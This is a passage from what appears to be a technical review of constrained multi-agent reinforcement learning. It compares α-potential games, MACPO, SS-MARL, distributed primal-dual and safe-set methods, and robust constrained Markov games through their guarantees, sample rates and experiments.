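In the paper's tests, two agents share a task, and their joint contribution $x_1x_2$ can be at most 0.15, while five agents send traffic through a network in which two links have limited capacity. In both tests, the possible gains fell to zero and every iterate satisfied the constraints.

These results depend on exact information. If an agent overestimates the slack, it may take too large a step and cross the bound, where the logarithm is undefined. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave noisy feedback and Markov games with several states to future work, so vehicles that learn from experience can't yet use the method.

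### Games that almost have a potential

Even the test games lack an exact potential, so a guarantee that tolerates some error would be more useful. Guo and colleagues introduced an approximate potential in *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023). A function $\Phi$ is an α-potential if, whenever one agent changes its policy, the change in $\Phi$ differs from that agent's gain by at most $\alpha$. Every finite Markov game has an α-potential for some $\alpha$, though a large $\alpha$ is of no use.

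*Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential* (Das and Eksin, 2024) adds shared cost bounds. The existence proof still applies. If a policy maximises a continuous α-potential $\Phi$ over the feasible policies, a permitted deviation can't raise $\Phi$, so the deviating agent gains at most $\alpha$. An ε-equilibrium therefore exists for every $\varepsilon>\alpha$ if at least one policy is feasible, again without the Slater condition.

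Suppose agent 2 in the two-agent example earns 4.1 instead of 4 when both choose action 2. If the agents take turns switching actions until they return to their starting actions, their gains now sum to 0.1 instead of 0. The best approximate potential divides this 0.1 equally among the four switches, so $\alpha=0.025$.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the three radio operators, who each want to match one colleague and avoid the other. In a cycle through six pairings, the operators gain 2 at every step, so $\alpha$ must be at least 2. But no operator can ever gain more than 2, so every feasible policy is already a 2-equilibrium.

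To find an equilibrium, Das and Eksin use a version of coordinate ascent for discounted games with several constraints. Agents estimate their gains from simulated episodes, and the one with the largest gain above $\varepsilon/2$ changes its policy. Estimation errors may account for $\varepsilon/4$ of this gain and the imperfect potential for another $\alpha$. Each change therefore raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon/4-\alpha$, which is positive only if $\varepsilon>4\alpha$. With rewards between −1 and 1, the algorithm stops with high probability after at most

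$$\frac{4n\,\alpha'}{\varepsilon-4\alpha},\qquad \alpha'=\alpha+\frac{2}{1-\gamma},$$

rounds. For two agents, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.025$, this is about 1,600 rounds for $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 16,000 for $\varepsilon=0.11$. For $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 or less there is no guarantee, because the agents might keep making changes that don't raise the potential.

The factor of 4 comes from how the proof divides the errors. With a more accurate solver and better estimates, the threshold for a change could be almost $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon/2$, and the same argument would work for any $\varepsilon$ above $\alpha$. The number of samples is polynomial, but its exponent depends on the CMDP solver, which also needs the Slater condition. The agents must also know $\alpha$, which Guo and colleagues compute by optimisation, but agents who are still learning the game's transition probabilities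 can't easily do so.

### The methods compared

The table leaves out constants and all quantities except the accuracy $\varepsilon$, the number of agents $n$, the number of steps $H$ and the slacks $\zeta$ and $c$. The last row is the primal-dual method of Feng and colleagues, which outputs a random draw from all rounds.

| Method | Games | Effort | Which policy is good | Within the bound while learning |
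|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate ascent, known model | Markov, shared constraints | $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds | the final one | yes |
| Coordinate ascent, simulator | Markov, one shared constraint | $H^8/(\varepsilon^3\zeta^2)$ samples | the final one | not needed in a simulator |
| Coordinate ascent, safe exploration | Markov, one shared constraint | $H^{10}/(\varepsilon^5c^2)$ samples | the final one | yes, with high probability |
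| iProxCMPG | Markov, identical costs | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps, or $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples | some iterate | not guaranteed |
| Log barrier | static, concave rewards, exact gradients | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps | some iterate | yes |
| Sequential best response | Markov with an α-potential | polynomial, for $\varepsilon>4\alpha$ only | the final one | every adopted policy |
| Primal-dual | Markov, one shared constraint | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples | a mixture | no, and the mixture meets it only on average |

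The rows measure different things, so a smaller exponent isn't always an advantage. A round of coordinate ascent solves one CMDP per agent, while a step of the log-barrier method is a single gradient update. No method in the table is guaranteed to find the best equilibrium.

Constraints appear to make learning slower. Jordan and colleagues compare the $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples their independent learners use with $\varepsilon^{-5}$ without constraints, and the $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples coordinate ascent uses with $\varepsilon^{-3}$ without constraints. They leave open whether either gap is necessary. With a simulator, constrained coordinate ascent also uses $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples, so its gap may come more from having to explore safely than from the constraints themselves.

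Most recent progress has been on games without cost bounds. In Etesami's *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), agents learn from their own realised rewards, in separate episodes or one continuous run. The error bound has separate terms for sampling noise, biased estimates, the size of $\alpha$, and how strongly the agents' actions affect transitions. In a 2026 review of related work, Etesami names Das and Eksin's method as the version with constraints and mentions no faster one. By that account, the 2024 rate of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ has not been improved for independent learners in Markov games with several states and a shared bound. The log-barrier method has a better rate, but only when there is a single state.

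## Methods for larger problems and what is proved about them

Most of the methods described so far store a probability for every action in every state. A simulated robot with 17 sensor readings has $10^{17}$ states even if each reading can take only ten values. Designers therefore use neural networks instead, which compute action probabilities from the readings and need far fewer parameters. The algorithms rely on sampled data and approximate updates, but the theorems about them usually apply to an exact version that would be too slow or too cautious to use.

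### Small steps in turn

Much of this work builds on MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation) and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Gu and colleagues published in 2023. Both methods are for agents that share a reward but each have their own cost bounds. An agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, so a collision between two agents adds to their costs only if it shows up in the next state.

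In MACPO, the agents update one after another, and each stays within a trust region, a limit on how far its new policy may differ from the old one. The limit is necessary because data from the old policies give poor estimates for very different ones. Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, restate the theory, which splits the team's gain into one term per agent. Each term is what that agent's change adds after the agents before it have changed. In the two-agent example, when the agents move from "both 1" to "both 2", the team loses 1 when agent 1 switches and gains 2 when agent 2 follows.

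Each agent maximises its own term minus a penalty for changing its policy. It can always get zero by keeping the old policy, so the common reward never falls. Agents that start at "both 1" stay there, because the first switch would lose 1 and keeping the old policy loses nothing.

To keep agent $i$ safe, the theory bounds its cost after all agents have changed their policies from $\pi$ to $\pi'$:

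$$V_{c_i}(\pi')\ \le\ V_{c_i}(\pi)+\Delta_i+\nu_i\sum_h D(\pi_h,\pi_h'),\qquad \nu_i=\frac{4\gamma M_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Costs here are discounted sums without the factor $1-\gamma$. $\Delta_i$ is the change that agent $i$ predicts from its own update, $D$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between an agent's old and new policies in any state, and $M_i$ is the most that one action can change the expected cost.

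The factor $\nu_i$ is large. It equals 39,600 if $\gamma=0.99$ and one action can cause at most one extra collision. An agent with a slack of half a collision is then guaranteed to stay safe only if the divergences sum to at most 0.000013. Even if only one agent changes its policy, it can shift a 50% action probability by only a quarter of a percentage point.

The result also requires that the agents know the exact value functions, see the whole state and start from a feasible policy. It doesn't establish where the updates lead, and Li and Azizan point out that MACPO has no convergence guarantee. Small steps can still help. If the agents in the two-agent example start at $(0.5,0.5)$ and change their probabilities by at most 0.05 per turn, they stop at about $(0.714,0.7)$, close to the best equilibrium. Coordinate ascent from the same start led to $(1,\tfrac12)$.

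### What remains in practice

The practical version replaces the largest divergence over all states with an average over sampled states. It also uses linear approximations of rewards and costs, which it estimates with neural networks. Because of these approximations, the new policy may violate a bound. The agent then takes a recovery step that only tries to lower the cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian uses a multiplier instead of a hard bound. The multiplier rises in response to violations during learning, and the duality gap can remain.

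Du and colleagues' own method, SS-MARL, uses the same kind of update with a graph neural network. Each agent receives messages from other agents and obstacles within range and combines them using learned weights. The combined message has the same length however many arrive, so a network trained with three agents can also control a larger group.

In the simplified update that Du and colleagues present, each agent checks its predicted cost assuming the others keep their old policies. This check can fail when several agents use the same slack, as happens in the two-agent example when both move from $(0.6,0.6)$ in the same round.

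SS-MARL's recovery step can handle several constraints, but it doesn't guarantee that they will all hold afterwards. It gives each violated constraint a weight that grows exponentially with the amount by which the cost exceeds its bound. If two costs exceed their bounds by 5 and 1, the first gets 98% of the weight, so the second may rise further. Constraints that currently hold get no weight, so the step may violate them.

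In the main test, three, six or nine simulated agents must reach their own goals among an equal number of obstacles. Each agent may have at most one expected collision per 100-step episode. The table gives the team's return, the collisions per agent, and the share of 100 test runs in which every agent arrived. The published collision figures appear to be team totals, because otherwise SS-MARL would exceed its bound with nine agents, and the paper claims that it meets the bound. The table therefore divides these figures by the number of agents.

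| Method | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL, one shared network | 2,606; 0.69; 100% | 4,892; 0.69; 93% | 3,622; 0.78; 3% |
| SS-MARL, separate networks | 2,469; 1.30; 100% | 3,285; 1.08; 38% | −1,472; 0.94; 0% |
| MACPO, one shared network | 1,482; 2.57; 87% | −588; 3.92; 0% | −3,832; 4.24; 0% |
| InforMARL, collision penalty in the reward | 2,323; 1.31; 98% | 3,477; 1.94; 52% | −3,161; 1.56; 0% |

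MACPO's agents exceeded their bound by a factor of 2.6 to 4.2, even though the exact version of the method has been proved safe. SS-MARL met the bound in all three settings only when its agents shared a network. In a smaller test with a looser bound of six collisions, its agents took shorter, riskier paths, and during training their costs settled around the bound rather than staying below it.

Du and colleagues also took agents trained in groups of three and tested them in groups of up to 96, in episodes of 200 steps. In the largest group, more than 90% of runs succeeded, with fewer than five collisions per agent. At the original bound's rate, only two would be allowed in 200 steps, so this result doesn't show that the bound carries over to larger groups. There were no collisions in two hardware tests, with three and six miniature vehicles, but a motion-capture system gave the vehicles their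 exact positions.

### Exchanging information with neighbours

SS-MARL combines information from all agents during training. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a method without a central trainer. The agents maximise their average reward, and each has its own constraint. An agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of its neighbours in a network.

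The policies are coupled, meaning that an agent's action probabilities depend on the states and the policy parameters of every agent within $\kappa_p$ links. In the paper's test, an agent gives 90% of the weight to its own parameters and 10% to the average of its neighbours'. Every agent uses data from different distances:

- states and actions from agents up to $2\kappa_p$ links away;
- rewards and constraint signals from up to $\kappa+2\kappa_p$ links away, where a larger $\kappa$ makes the gradient more accurate;
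- policy parameters and multipliers from direct neighbours only, over a separate network that may change over time.

Direct neighbours also share their estimates of every other agent's parameters and multipliers. Dai and colleagues present this as a way to limit the exposure of sensitive information, but they also prove that every agent's estimates converge to the true values, so each agent eventually learns all the parameters and multipliers. Each agent also has to store estimates for the whole network.

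Ignoring distant rewards causes an error in the gradient that shrinks roughly like $\gamma^{(\kappa+1)/\kappa_p}$, but the constant in front is large. For 25 agents, $\gamma=0.9$, $\kappa_p=1$ and the other constants equal to 1, it is 10,000, so $\kappa$ would have to be 109 to guarantee an error below 0.1. That is far more than the greatest possible distance between two of the agents, which is 24 links when they form a single line.

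The main theorem shows that, with high probability, at least one of the policies is nearly stationary, meaning that small changes to its parameters barely change the priced reward. The squared slope is of order $\varepsilon$, plus the error from ignoring distant rewards. Reaching this accuracy takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds, each with on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ sampled runs. Reducing the slope to 0.1 requires $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and therefore about $10^8$ runs, ignoring constant factors.

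A stationary point need not be an equilibrium. Suppose the agents in the two-agent example use softmax policies, which turn unrestricted parameters into probabilities. Near 0 or 1, even a large change in a parameter hardly changes the probability. At $(0.99,0.01)$ with a multiplier of zero, the squared slope is therefore only about 0.0005. Yet agent 2 could raise the reward from 2.03 to about 3 without breaking the shared bound.

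Dai and colleagues state that their guarantee does not imply feasibility either. One reason is that the theorem's step sizes let the multipliers rise only very slowly. In round $m$, an agent's multiplier rises by its excess cost divided by $2mN$, where $N$ is the number of agents. With 25 agents and a constant excess cost of 1, the multiplier reaches about 0.2 after 10,000 rounds and would need more than $10^{21}$ rounds to reach 1.

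Dai and colleagues test their algorithm on 25 transmitters with limits on how often they transmit. They report better performance than earlier algorithms and check only empirically that the limits are met. The test doesn't quite fit the theorem, which assumes that an agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. In the test, a transmission earns a reward only if no other agent uses the same access point.

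### A safe set instead of a budget

Li and Azizan require $h(s)\ge0$ in every state the agents visit, so their method has to find the states from which the agents can stay safe forever. For a joint policy that visits $s_0,s_1,\dots$, they define the safety value

$$V_h(s_0)=\inf_{t\ge0}\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}h(s_t),\qquad 0<\gamma_h<1,$$

which is negative exactly when the agents break the requirement at some point. The states with $V_h\ge0$ form the safe set of the policy. Once the agents are inside this set, following the policy keeps them there.

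Each agent has two policies, one that makes the team as safe as possible and one that pursues the common reward. The agents first improve their safety policies in turn, so that the safe set never shrinks. Next, they improve their reward policies in turn, but only with actions that lead to a state in the safe set. In all other states, they copy their safety policies.

Taking turns also ensures that every agent has a permitted action. When agent 1 changes its action, it checks that the new joint action is safe if the others keep their current actions. Agent 2 can therefore keep its own action, and so can each agent after it. When a state first enters the safe set, the agents start from their safety policies, which are safe by definition. With ten agents and five actions each, one round of turns compares 50 actions per state, while a joint search would compare almost ten million joint actions.

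Once the safe set stops changing, the common reward cannot fall, and it must eventually stop rising because there are finitely many states and actions. No agent can then raise the reward alone without leaving the safe set, so the result is a generalised Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes exact calculations and a reward that all agents share. With different rewards, the argument would fail because one agent's improvement could lower another's reward. Random transitions are allowed if every possible next state is safe.

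The safe set the agents find limits how good their equilibrium can be. Suppose a machine is safe only if two robots press separate buttons at the same time, and neither robot presses at first. Pressing alone doesn't make the machine safe, so neither robot starts. The method then finds no safe state, even though the robots could stay safe forever by both pressing.

In the exact method, every intermediate policy is safe if the agents start in the safe set found so far. The neural version, MADAC, lacks this guarantee. It can't search all the safe actions when actions are continuous, so it penalises unsafe ones with a multiplier for each agent. Li and Azizan say that the convergence proof does not generally apply to MADAC.

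The safety value can also make safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart. If the agents stay safe forever, the discount factor pushes the terms towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly zero. A state that leads to a violation of size 1 after 100 steps has a value of only about −0.006 if $\gamma_h=0.95$. Neural networks estimate these values with some error, and even a small error can misclassify a state as safe or unsafe. Li and Azizan leave out a term, common in earlier work, that would give states with a positive margin a positive value.

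MADAC was tested on three simulated robots, with each robot's joints divided among two to four agents. The robots must run fast without tipping over, and two of them also have a speed limit. Over five training runs per setting, MADAC achieved higher reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with equal or fewer violations. However, it was not safe during training. On the simplest robot, MADAC and MAPPO-Lagrangian first learned to run too fast and only later to respect the limit, while MACPO had fewer violations early in training.

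### When the model may be wrong

All these guarantees assume that the transition probabilities are fixed. In a robust Markov game, they may instead take any values in an uncertainty set, and each agent maximises its reward in the worst case. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies such games without cost bounds and uses a standard kind of uncertainty set:

$$P=(1-R)\,P^0+R\,Q .$$

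Here $P^0$ is the best available estimate, $Q$ can be any distribution over next states, and $R$ between 0 and 1 measures the uncertainty.

In *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine uncertain transitions with cost bounds. They propose a robust and feasible Nash equilibrium, which extends the constrained equilibrium to uncertain transitions. Computing one exactly is intractable, so they replace the problem with an easier relaxation that gives an upper bound.

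The usual existence proof may fail here because a policy has a different occupancy measure under each possible model. A policy that averages two others under one model may not average them under another, so the best responses may not form a convex set. Chang and colleagues use the relaxation to prove existence with Kakutani's theorem. They also use it to derive an algorithm that alternates between solving for the worst case and updating the multipliers. If the relaxation is tight, meaning it loses nothing compared with the original problem, the algorithm provably finds an exact robust equilibrium. The only experiment is on a small grid.

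A one-agent example shows how a relaxation can fail to be tight. Suppose a drone flies with probability $x$ in a tailwind of unknown strength $w$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is $x(1+w)$, and its expected damage $xw$ may be at most 1/2. Reward is lowest at $w=0$, and damage is highest at $w=1$. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* requires a single agent's policy to account for each worst case separately. Under this requirement, the drone flies half the time and earns at least 1/2.

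One way to simplify the problem is to penalize damage in the reward and look for a single wind strength that is worst for the penalized reward. The best upper bound this gives is 1. With a penalty weight of zero, the drone reaches that bound by always flying, which causes twice the permitted damage in full wind. If the wind instead slows the drone down, so that the reward is $x(2-w)$, full wind is worst for both reward and damage. A penalty weight of 1 then gives an upper bound of 1/2, so the relaxation is tight.

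For the single-agent problem, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* avoids this difficulty by working directly with the constraints instead of multipliers. Chang and colleagues keep the multipliers, so their guarantee of an exact equilibrium depends on tightness, and it does not ensure safety during learning.

### If one agent does something else

All these methods assume that every agent runs the same algorithm. In MACPO, an agent that never changes its policy causes no problem, because the others can treat it as part of the environment. But if an agent changes its policy freely, the bound on the others' costs becomes useless. With the numbers above, changing one probability from 50% to 60% adds about 800 to the bound, while an agent that incurs at most one unit of cost per step can never have a total discounted cost above 100. SS-MARL has the same weakness and also depends on messages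 from other agents.

In Dai and colleagues' method, an agent can gain by overstating its multiplier. The other agents adjust their policies to help it meet its constraint, and they give this more weight when its reported multiplier is higher. False reports also spread through the network, because agents pass on one another's estimates.

Li and Azizan's method checks safety against the actions that the other agents are supposed to take. If a car enters a junction because another car is supposed to brake, and the other car doesn't, both may leave the safe set immediately. The first car could guard against this by treating the other car's choice as random, in which case the method's version for random transitions allows only actions that are safe whatever the other car does. This leaves fewer safe states, and possibly none at a busy junction.

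A robust game can cover an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent follows its policy with probability $1-R$ at each step and otherwise acts arbitrarily, the resulting transition probabilities belong to the uncertainty set above. With $R=0.1$, the other agents are prepared for one that errs in a tenth of all steps, provided that its mistakes affect their rewards and costs only through the next state. To cover an agent that never follows its policy, $R$ would have to be 1, and the others would have to prepare for every possible next state.
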